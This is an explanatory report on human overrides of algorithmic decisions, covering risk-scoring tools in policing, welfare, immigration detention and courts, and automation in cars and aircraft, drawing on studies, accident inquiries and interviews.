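In January 2022 Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack at their home outside Madrid. VioGén rated her at low risk, and the police accepted the rating. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. Officers can use information the system lacks to overrule a score only if someone has gathered it. Hemid herself was tired and wanted to go home. Neighbours had heard her screams and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but both told the Times that the police had not interviewed them.

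The Basque police use a different form, with 20 questions, and send the result to a judge. In *Judging the algorithm*, Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos (2022) describe a woman they call María, who reported her ex-husband in 2018 and received a low risk score. The judge decided that the risk was high. Her ex-husband had been stalking her and her daughter, walking around their home and ringing the entryphone, and the form had no question about stalking. The case is close to Meehl's broken-leg example. Valdivia and colleagues also found that the tool gives a low rating to about half of the high-risk cases, so a judge there has good reason to look for facts the form leaves out.

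Spain has used a new version, VioGén 2, since October 2024, and a new police protocol followed in mid-2025 (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure*, 2025). The software can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk, and officers must enter more information about her (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). The government says that the forms have new indicators and that better calibration reduces errors (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, 2025). Removing the lowest rating will help women only if the next level up brings them more protection.

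### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Poland's job centres had an even lower override rate. From 2014 they sorted unemployed people into three profiles, using 24 pieces of information. Eight came from registration, such as age and disability. The rest came from a computer-based interview in which clerks had to match open answers to fixed lists, such as a list of 22 main obstacles to finding work. About two-thirds of people were in the second profile, which received the most help. Around 30 per cent were in the third, for people with serious difficulties, and in practice the centres offered them little.

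Clerks at Polish job centres could reject the computer's profiling result, but early statistics showed that they changed just under one in 100. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, which reports the figure, attributes this mainly to lack of time and also to fear of supervisors. Yet in an official evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed.

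The count also leaves out cases where someone influenced a result without overruling it. The records could show these cases as agreement. Clerks sometimes adjusted decisions to suit the person in front of them. After the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained and published the questions and scoring rules, some unemployed people learned how to answer to get the profile they wanted.

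The scheme ended because the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the tool could use. The ruling had little to do with the tool's accuracy. The government then moved to abolish profiling by December 2019.

### Immigration detention in the United States

How often officials overrule software depends heavily on what the software recommends. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that detains people it wants to deport, had a tool that recommended release, detention or referral to a supervisor. On 5 June 2017 ICE removed the option to recommend release and cut referrals by two-thirds. The tool then recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

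*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and after that date. The chance of release, including release on bond, fell from around 10 per cent to around 5 per cent. A gradual change in enforcement would not produce such a sudden drop, but the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the new recommendations may not explain the whole fall.

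Before the change, ICE officers rejected well over half of the recommendations to release and almost none of the recommendations to detain. Afterwards they rejected recommendations to detain only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to reverse them when they did. Judges in Virginia, by contrast, rejected 57 per cent of recommendations for diversion from prison and 27 per cent of recommendations against it. Hausman suggests that ICE officers follow advice to detain so closely because, unlike judges, they answer to superiors.

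An invented example shows how this affects the override rate. Suppose the tool recommends release for 10 people out of 100 and detention for 90. Officers reject six of the releases and none of the detentions, so the override rate is 6 per cent and four people are released. The agency then stops the tool from recommending release. The tool recommends detention for all 100, officers reject one recommendation, and the override rate falls to 1 per cent. Officers and software now agree more often because the agency has changed the software to suit the officers' existing preference, and three more people are in detention.

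### Why the rates differ so much

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania falls between these extremes. Its child protection hotline has used a statistical tool since August 2016 to score reports of maltreatment. The highest scores carry a "mandatory" flag for investigation, though a supervisor can overrule it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) and *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) both measured how often supervisors did so. The table lists their figures alongside the others, including three from medical studies described earlier.

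| System and recommendation | Who may overrule, and in which direction | Share overruled | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén: risk level for a victim of violence | Police officers, upwards only | About 5% | 2014 | Zurita Bayona, cited by Eticas |
| Polish job centres: one of three profiles | Clerks, who could refuse any result | Just under 1% | Soon after 2014 | Early statistics, cited by AlgorithmWatch |
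| ICE: release | Officers and supervisors, towards detention | Well over half | Before June 2017 | Hausman |
| ICE: detention | Officers and supervisors, towards release | Almost none | Before June 2017, and slightly more afterwards | Hausman |
| Allegheny County: "mandatory" investigation | Supervisors, towards no investigation | 34% | 2016–17 | De-Arteaga and colleagues |
| Allegheny County: the same flag, recalculated | Supervisors, towards no investigation | 21% | 2016–18 | Cheng and colleagues |
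| German breast screening: alert on an image marked unsuspicious | Radiologists, towards no further action | Nearly three-quarters | Published 2025 | Eisemann and colleagues |
| Hospital scans: warning of a blood clot in the lung | Radiologists, towards no clot | 30%, then 12% by the second year | Published 2026 | Goldsmith-Pinkham |
| Kenyan clinics: red alert about a patient's care | Clinical officers, towards their own plan | 23%, with another 57% followed in part | Published 2026 | Agweyu and colleagues |

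False alarms explain much of the variation in override rates. Doctors dismiss most drug-interaction warnings from hospital prescribing software, and many of those warnings do not matter for the patient concerned. A tool can catch most dangerous cases and still be wrong about most of the cases it flags. Martínez Garay (2016), in *Conceptual errors in violence risk assessments*, made this point about RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will be violent again. Responding to a study that had rated the tool's predictions very favourably, she argued for separating its sensitivity (the share of future offenders it flags) from its predictive value (the share of flagged people who go on to offend).

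Suppose 100 out of 1,000 prisoners would commit a violent crime. A tool flags 70 of them, along with 180 of the other 900, so its sensitivity is 70 per cent but its predictive value is only 28 per cent. An official with perfect foresight would overrule 180 of the 250 flags, or 72 per cent. She would also overrule the tool for 30 of the 750 people it did not flag, or 4 per cent. Override rates for flagged and unflagged people can therefore differ widely even when the same official uses the same tool and makes no mistakes.

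Spanish police officers using VioGén could raise a risk score but not lower it, so they could overrule the system only when they thought it had rated the risk too low. Doctors who overrule hospital alerts are mostly rejecting warnings. One would therefore expect a lower override rate in Spain than in hospitals, even if police officers and doctors were equally willing to disagree with software. The 5 per cent of scores that officers raised may still have been too few. Between 8 and 14 per cent of women in the two lowest risk groups reported new harm, so an officer with perfect foresight would have raised more scores, although real officers could not have known which ones to raise.

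The default also affects how often people overrule a system. A drug warning interrupts a doctor who has already decided what to prescribe, and she can carry on by dismissing it. An officer sees the VioGén score before recording her own view, and raising it commits her colleagues to patrols. Allegheny's procedure is closer to the doctor's, because the caseworker gathers the facts and makes a recommendation before running the tool. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher, told the Times that people should state their decision before they see the software's.

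Overruling usually takes time, which many officials lack. A police commander in Seville told the Times that about 20 new cases of gender violence arrive every day, and some Basque judges have an hour to decide on protective measures. Eticas cites 2020 research that found Spanish officers relied on the automatic score more when the pandemic increased their workload. But time alone can't explain how often officials overrule systems. Allegheny's supervisors had to document their reasons for overruling mandatory flags, and they still overruled between a fifth and a third of them.

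Blame may matter more than paperwork, since accepting a score may protect a police officer from blame, as Albright described for Kentucky's judges. The score can also influence the next official who handles the case. In 2016 VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman at negligible risk, and a judge cited that rating when refusing her a restraining order. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* recommends that officers write a justification for every score. Accepting a score would then take about as much effort as changing it and would leave a similar record.

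Doctors may also reject advice because they have a different threshold for ordering tests. Research cited by Bergamaschi and colleagues found that language models recommend more tests and referrals than the doctors treating the patients do, which would raise costs considerably.

Even a careful count depends on definitions, as the two figures for Allegheny show. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the flags staff saw. Cheng and colleagues used scores the county recalculated afterwards, covered a longer period, and worked from data the county later corrected. The corrected data show fewer investigations overall, so 21 per cent is probably too low.

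A count of overrides also can't distinguish decisions that a system influenced from decisions that happened to agree with it, as the Dane County trial showed. Officers accepted 95 per cent of VioGén scores, but nobody knows how many of those scores matched what they would have decided alone.

### Whether Allegheny's workers caught wrong scores

A software fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues study the quality of overrulings. The tool scores families from 1 to 20, using records of earlier contact with child protection, criminal justice and other services. For more than a year after the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with staff decisions on about 11,800 referrals from before and after the launch.

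Staff investigated about 45 per cent of referrals both before and after they had the tool, but the tool influenced which ones they chose. Among families whose correct score was high enough for a mandatory flag, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent. Staff decisions still followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of the families whose risk it understated and about 30 per cent of the rest. After investigation, the agency opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15 per cent of the second.

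The workers did less well with scores that were too high. They overruled 34 per cent of all mandatory flags and 43 per cent of those that appeared only because of the fault. That is better than chance, but they still followed most of the mistaken flags. The formula given at the start sets a harder test, because it requires most overrulings to be right. If 200 of 1,000 flags were mistaken, workers overruling at these rates would reject 86 mistaken flags and 254 correct ones. Most overrulings would be right only if more than about 40 per cent of all flags were mistaken. The true share was probably lower, because most displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones.

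That calculation is unfair to the workers because it treats a flag as correct whenever the tool computed it properly, and a properly computed flag can still be a poor reason to investigate a family. The study shows that staff could make up for missing data, but it can't show whether they improved on the tool when it worked as intended.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still hear the allegation and look up the family's records, which still held the correct information. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They may not have noticed any errors, since someone who formed her view from the records and gave the score only a little weight would produce the same pattern. New staff who have always had a score might rely on it more, but the study has no data on them.

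People sometimes correct errors in only one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow those that were too lenient.

### Whether overruling narrowed racial gaps

Cheng and colleagues estimated what would have happened in Allegheny County if the tool had decided alone, with every family scoring 15 or more investigated. They first reported that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 when workers made the decisions. The county then sent them corrected data, and they repeated the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues' *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022).

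| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The workers' decisions clearly showed less disparity than the tool's would have. But the disparity hardly changed when the tool was introduced, so the workers did more to stop the tool from widening it than to reduce the existing disparity.

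On the corrected figures, the simulated rule would also have investigated more of these children than the workers did, about 59 per cent compared with about 47 per cent. Cheng and colleagues chose a cutoff of 15 partly because, in the original data, it gave nearly the same overall rate as the workers. In those data the workers had the smaller gap at every cutoff from 10 to 20, which suggests that the finding does not depend on the choice of cutoff, though 15 produced one of the largest gaps.

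A narrower gap would be an improvement only if the tool was sending investigators to Black families who did not need them, and the accuracy figures don't show whether it was. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the family again within two months. By that measure, the tool was right more often than the workers in the original data (51.0 against 46.5 per cent) but less often in the corrected data (48.4 against 50.4 per cent), and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. A more basic problem with the measure is that investigating a family makes the child more likely to enter foster care.

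In 2021, when the county was using a later version of the tool, the researchers watched and interviewed 13 workers to find out why they disagreed with it. One caseworker wanted to screen out a referral with the maximum score of 20, about a family that had a long history with the agency and had used public mental health services more than 50 times. The child was already in custody, so she thought an investigation would achieve nothing. Another wanted to investigate a family with a low score after a repeat report that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed psychiatric medicine.

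Workers believed the tool scored families too high when they had a long record with public services, and too low when they could pay for private care. Black families in the county had more such records on average, so correcting for this would narrow the racial gap even if nobody considered race. Some of the workers' beliefs about the tool were too simple. According to the county's documentation, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 per cent of families. Workers were also judging whether a child was in danger now, while the tool estimated the chance of foster care or another report within two years.

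## Tests, operating records and accident inquiries in driving and flying

Allegheny's workers could look through a family's records before rejecting a score, but a driver or pilot may have only seconds to overrule a machine that has already acted.

The person's attention also fades because the machine seldom errs. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, using examples mainly from industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask people to supervise the automation. But even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Skills also fade without practice, so someone who takes over in an unusual situation may be clumsy, and needs time to work out what is going on.

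Making the computer fail more often would keep operators alert, but Bainbridge thought it would also destroy their trust in it. She concluded that only a reliable automatic response can handle failures that unfold within a few seconds. If engineers can't provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

### Levels of driving automation

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry's standard, defines six levels of driving automation by the roles of the person and the system.

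| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system can't cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | Person and system share the task | Person | Person |
| 2 | System | Person | Person, with or without a warning |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, in limited conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

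Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are both Level 2 systems, so the driver must notice when the system makes a mistake. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car signals her to take over. Carmakers sometimes advertise a "Level 2-Plus", but an interviewee who worked on the standard that defines the levels told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that no such level exists. Bainbridge's argument applies most directly to Level 2, which leaves the driver with little to do except watch.

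### How long drivers need to take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. On average, drivers braked, steered or pressed a button 2.72 seconds after an alert or the appearance of a hazard. A car at 70 mph covers about 85 metres in that time.

Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 seconds to 19.79 seconds, with the longest in an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The table shows differences between conditions within the same studies.

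| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Having one's eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Receiving an alert, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Hearing an alert, compared with only seeing one (few studies) | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |

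The last row suggests that the overall average is too low for real roads, where a driver may face her first emergency after months of trouble-free driving. But people took longer when they had more time, so some of the slower results came from people who saw no need to hurry. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that average takeover times hide the slowest drivers, who are most likely to crash. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that faster takeovers went with harsher acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. This doesn't prove that drivers should take longer, because a more dangerous situation could cause both a fast reaction and a crash.

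### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with one operator in the driving seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

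| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car detected the woman but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other", then became "bicycle" |
| 1.2 | The software calculated that a collision was imminent and suppressed braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
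| 0.2 | The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the wheel |

The software discarded the woman's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it couldn't recognize that she was crossing. Uber had introduced the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when the pause began. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking system to avoid radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

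The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and still stop. The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds falls within that range, so most attentive drivers, though not all, would probably have stopped in time. In experiments where people were holding a device, the average was 3.61 seconds.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. She had been streaming a video and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about "automation complacency", the tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash.

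### The Tesla crash in Mountain View

Five days later, a Tesla on Autopilot left its lane on a Californian motorway and hit a barrier at 71 mph, killing the driver, Walter Huang. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the car steered left 5.9 seconds before impact, into the paved triangle between the main lanes and an exit. Two seconds later it lost track of the vehicle ahead and accelerated towards the speed Huang had set. Huang did not brake or steer. The forward collision warning gave no alert because it was not designed to detect that kind of barrier.

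The investigators concluded that the probable cause was Autopilot's steering error and Huang's failure to respond, likely because he was playing a game on his phone and relied too much on the system. They also criticised how Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention. Autopilot checked for slight pressure on the steering wheel, which is a poor indicator of where a driver is looking. If it detected none, it showed a visual warning, sounded two further warnings over the next 25 seconds, and slowed the car five seconds after that. Huang's car hit the barrier less than six seconds after its first steering error.

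The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports that Autopilot had steered Huang's car towards the same area days before the crash, and that he had overruled it in time. He had told relatives that this had happened there before. Knowing about the fault therefore didn't guarantee that he would be watching when it recurred.

### American investigations into Tesla since then

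The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) warns drivers early enough when fog, glare or dust obscures its cameras' view. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to the stage that usually precedes a recall (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The inquiry covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports nine incidents, one of them fatal, and six more under review. In July the agency asked Tesla for more information (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

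Under the SAE definition, a driver using a Level 2 system must be ready to take over even without a warning. The inquiry still treats a late or missing warning as a possible defect, which makes sense if drivers can't watch as steadily as the definition requires.

NHTSA opened a separate inquiry in October 2025 into cars that ran red lights or drove into the wrong lane. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). NHTSA has closed another inquiry, into 695,000 Teslas that slowed down unexpectedly, because it found little evidence of danger (Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026)).

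Drivers can also cause fatal crashes by overruling these systems. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. Fortune (2026) reports that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. The car's data indicate that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone (NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026)). These findings are preliminary, and the data don't show whether he meant to overrule the software or pressed the wrong pedal.

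### Cars with nobody to take over

No one on board a driverless taxi can correct its driving. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 with a few cars that have no steering wheel or pedals. The agency is examining how Tesla certified that the cars meet federal safety standards.

Waymo, Google's sister company, has run driverless taxis for longer. When one of its cars encounters something confusing, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a question to remote staff, who look at the camera images and answer or suggest a route. The car keeps control and can reject the suggestion. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the machine gives advice and a person has final authority. It also means that remote staff don't have to react within seconds over a data link.

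Remote advice can be delayed when many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but some requested confirmation from staff. The volume of requests delayed replies, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Kusano and colleagues (2025), in a study by Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Serious crashes are rare, so the first figure is imprecise. Waymo also had an interest in the result, but the difference is too large to dismiss. It shows that a car can be safer than ordinary drivers without anyone on board to overrule it. We can't tell from the study how much the remote staff contributed, or whether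 an attentive person in the driving seat would have made the cars safer still.

### Who answers for the car's mistakes

Accident investigators look for causes and leave blame to the courts. In the Tempe case, prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, although the company had designed the braking pause and switched off Volvo's system. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

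Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can't legally drive itself until the government has authorised it and a company has accepted responsibility for how it drives. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge". Prosecutors can't charge her with speeding or dangerous driving caused by the feature, but she must still insure the car and keep it roadworthy. If the car signals her to take over, it must give her enough time to do so, and she becomes responsible for the driving again when that time runs out. For journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on duties such as dealing with breakdowns.

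The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The scheme won't protect the driver of a Level 2 car, who remains liable for mistakes she was supposed to catch. Under the Act, a company has to build a car that can drive safely without the attention of the person in the seat, and can't transfer responsibility to her merely by telling her to stay alert.

### The collision over Überlingen

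Pilots faced the question of whether to obey a machine earlier than drivers did. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by their radio signals. If two equipped aircraft come too close, their systems coordinate so that one crew hears an order to climb and the other an order to descend.

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, most of them children, and a Boeing cargo plane with a crew of two were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling two workstations while his colleague rested. Technicians had taken part of the radar system and the main telephone line out of service. Germany's accident investigation bureau set out the sequence in its 2004 report:

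1. Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS warned both crews of traffic nearby.
2. Seven seconds later, the controller noticed the danger and told the Tupolev to descend.
3. After another seven seconds, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's crew had just begun to descend, and although the co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, they continued down.
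4. The controller, who couldn't see the TCAS orders, repeated his instruction to the Tupolev.
5. The Boeing's crew reported that they were descending on a TCAS order, but the controller had turned to his other workstation.
6. The aircraft collided at about 35,000 feet, and all 71 people died.

The planes would probably have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS, with one climbing while the other descended, or if the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev passed below it, as the controller intended. The crews died because one followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. In the arithmetic given at the start, an overruling is right or wrong by itself, but whether this one was right depended on what another crew was doing at the same moment.

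The investigators found that the Tupolev's crew had been working under international, national and company instructions on TCAS that were incomplete and partly contradictory. A similar conflict between a controller's instructions and a TCAS order had almost caused a collision between two Japanese airliners in January 2001. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS order even when a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

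### How often pilots obey

After the new rule took effect, Kuchar and Drumm (2007), of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, used radar near Boston to check how pilots responded to TCAS orders to climb.

| Pilot's response | Share of orders |
|---|---|
| As quick and strong as TCAS assumes | 13% |
| In the right direction, but slower or weaker | 63% |
| In the opposite direction | 24% |

If two crews each had an independent 76 per cent chance of moving in the right direction, both would do so in only about 58 per cent of encounters. The real danger was smaller than this suggests, because many alerts concern aircraft that would have missed each other anyway, and some pilots may have seen the other aircraft and judged it safe to disobey. But a pilot can mistake one aircraft for another, and she can't see what instruction TCAS has given the other crew.

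These figures are old, and better training may have improved compliance. Since 2009 Airbus has also offered an autopilot that flies the TCAS manoeuvre itself. With this system, a pilot complies with the order by default but can still disconnect the autopilot.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes show the danger of giving a machine too much power over the pilot. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it pointing dangerously high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual.

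On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times with a switch on the control column, but each time, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after he released the switch. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor also triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. This crew knew about MCAS and cut the power to its motor. They then had to adjust the tail with a hand wheel, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn it. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people. American and French investigators said the crew should also have reduced their speed, but the Ethiopian report did not list their failure to do so as a cause.

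Both crews formally had final authority, but to use it they had to diagnose a fault while the same sensor was setting off several other alarms. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had not simulated those alarms when it tested how pilots would respond to MCAS. Before the aircraft carried passengers again, Boeing changed the software so that it compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and never pushes the nose down more than a pilot can counteract by pulling back on the controls.

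### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried a system that automatically takes control to avoid hitting the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If the pilot hasn't pulled up by the last safe moment, the system rolls the wings level and climbs. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

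The system's designers put avoiding harm and not obstructing the pilot ahead of preventing crashes. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have acted, and the pilot can override it. Because it intervenes so late and so briefly, a conscious pilot rarely has a reason to override it.

### When the machine gets the last word

| System | Time to decide | What can mislead it | Could people follow conflicting orders? | Who prevails |
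|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Under a minute | A missing or faulty signal from the other aircraft | Yes, two crews and a controller | TCAS, by rule |
| F-16 ground avoidance | A second or two | A wrong map or position | No | The machine, unless the pilot overrides it |
| Original MCAS | Seconds, repeatedly | One faulty sensor | No | The pilot on paper, often the machine in practice |
| Level 2 car | Seconds | Poor visibility or an unfamiliar object | No | The driver |
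| Waymo taxi | Seconds | An unfamiliar situation | Yes, if remote staff could also steer | The car |

A machine should get the final decision only if it has reliable information and a way to detect when that information is wrong. Speed alone isn't enough, since MCAS also acted within seconds. The case for a fixed rule is stronger where two people could receive conflicting orders, because even one person's good judgement can cause a collision if the other follows a different plan.

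Level 2 cars are a hard case because their software is not reliable enough to have final authority, but its errors can kill within the few seconds that an inattentive driver needs to take over. Giving the driver final authority is reasonable only if the car can keep her attention or operates only where she has more time to take over. In the Mountain View report, the NTSB recommended both better driver monitoring and limits on where the system can operate.

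### The accidents that didn't happen

Inquiries begin with accidents, so they mostly miss the cases where someone overruled the system and prevented one. Suppose a driving system makes 1,000 errors, each of which will cause a crash unless the driver catches it. If drivers catch 990, investigators will study ten crashes. If drivers catch only 500, investigators will study 500. The driver failed in every crash investigated, so the reports would read much the same in both cases, although the drivers in the first were far better supervisors.

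Huang's earlier correction is known only because he later died at the same spot. Similarly, the day before the Lion Air aircraft crashed, another crew faced the same MCAS fault, cut the power to the motor and flew on to Jakarta by hand. If the airline had repaired the sensor properly that night, few people would have heard of that flight. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that safety experts too often treat variation in how people act as a weakness, even though automated systems depend on people adapting to what designers did not foresee.

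Company records could fill the gap, but they can be selective too. Senator Markey's office argues in a letter that Tesla's published safety data leave out crashes from which the company received no data, and so may undercount the most serious ones.

Schwall and colleagues (2020) examined 6.1 million miles of driving by Waymo's automated cars around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained person ready to overrule the car by taking over. Whenever that person took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done alone. There were 18 actual collisions or minor contacts, and the simulations indicated that the drivers had prevented another 29. If the simulations were right, the drivers prevented more than half of the contacts that would otherwise have occurred. That figure depends on Waymo's own model of how other road users would have reacted, and it is weak evidence about commuters using Autopilot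 because these drivers were professionals supervising a car under test.

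## Interviews and surveys on why people follow or overrule

Court records and software logs can show that an official overruled an algorithm's recommendation, but they rarely show why. Researchers have interviewed officials and watched them work to learn their reasons, and have also found overrulings that never appear in the records.

### Judges who ignored Pennsylvania's sentencing tool

In July 2020 Pennsylvania introduced a points system that estimates how likely an offender is to be convicted again within three years of leaving prison. Judges never see the score. If it is low or high, the words "Additional Information" appear on the sentencing form, which means the judge should consider ordering a background report. The state hoped these reports would help judges find people suited to alternatives to prison.

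For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in five counties, three probation officers and four current or former staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. The commission's figures also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

Few of the judges had weighed the tool's advice and rejected it. Most had settled habits, such as ordering a report in every trial case or almost never ordering one. Nearly half thought the reports told them little, and others did not know where the recommendation appeared. One judge did not believe the county had such a tool and telephoned a supervising judge during the interview.

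Some judges had a reason that could improve a decision. A report can take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail. A judge who refused to hold someone for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so" was considering the extra time in jail, which the tool leaves out.

About half the judges worried that a score leaves out a defendant's humanity, and some suspected racial bias. But Pruss argues that distrust was a secondary reason for ignoring the tool, because several judges who ignored it liked other risk tools. After years of public criticism, the commission had removed the scores from the judges' view, which left them little to use.

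Pruss discloses that she has campaigned against such tools, but the commission's figures support her main finding. Only 17 per cent of the judges she approached took part. Some declined because they knew nothing about the tool, so she may have underestimated how many judges ignored it.

The records can't show whether a judge overruled a recommendation or never read it. A judge who orders a report in every case without reading the recommendations will also appear to follow every suggestion to order one.

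### Scores as cover in four large courts

Bail judges usually see the scores. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) draws on interviews with 27 of the 61 judges who heard bail cases in four large American courts, interviews with 46 pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders, and 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts.

These judges used the scores selectively. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, found them most useful when he had rushed into court without reading the file. Judge Hall said that when a victim wanted someone locked up, he sometimes cited the score to justify setting a bond instead. When a score didn't support their decision, judges announced the decision "despite" it and gave a brief reason.

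This supports Albright's explanation that recommendations protect judges from blame. Esthappan concludes that judges mainly used scores to justify harsh decisions, but Judge Hall used one to justify a lenient decision. The study did not measure how often judges used scores in each way, or how the scores affected who was released.

Judge Garcia overruled scores in both directions. She rejected a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected his long criminal record. She also complained that the tool didn't account for weapons. Esthappan later watched her detain a man with a low score who had carried a gun with a high-capacity magazine.

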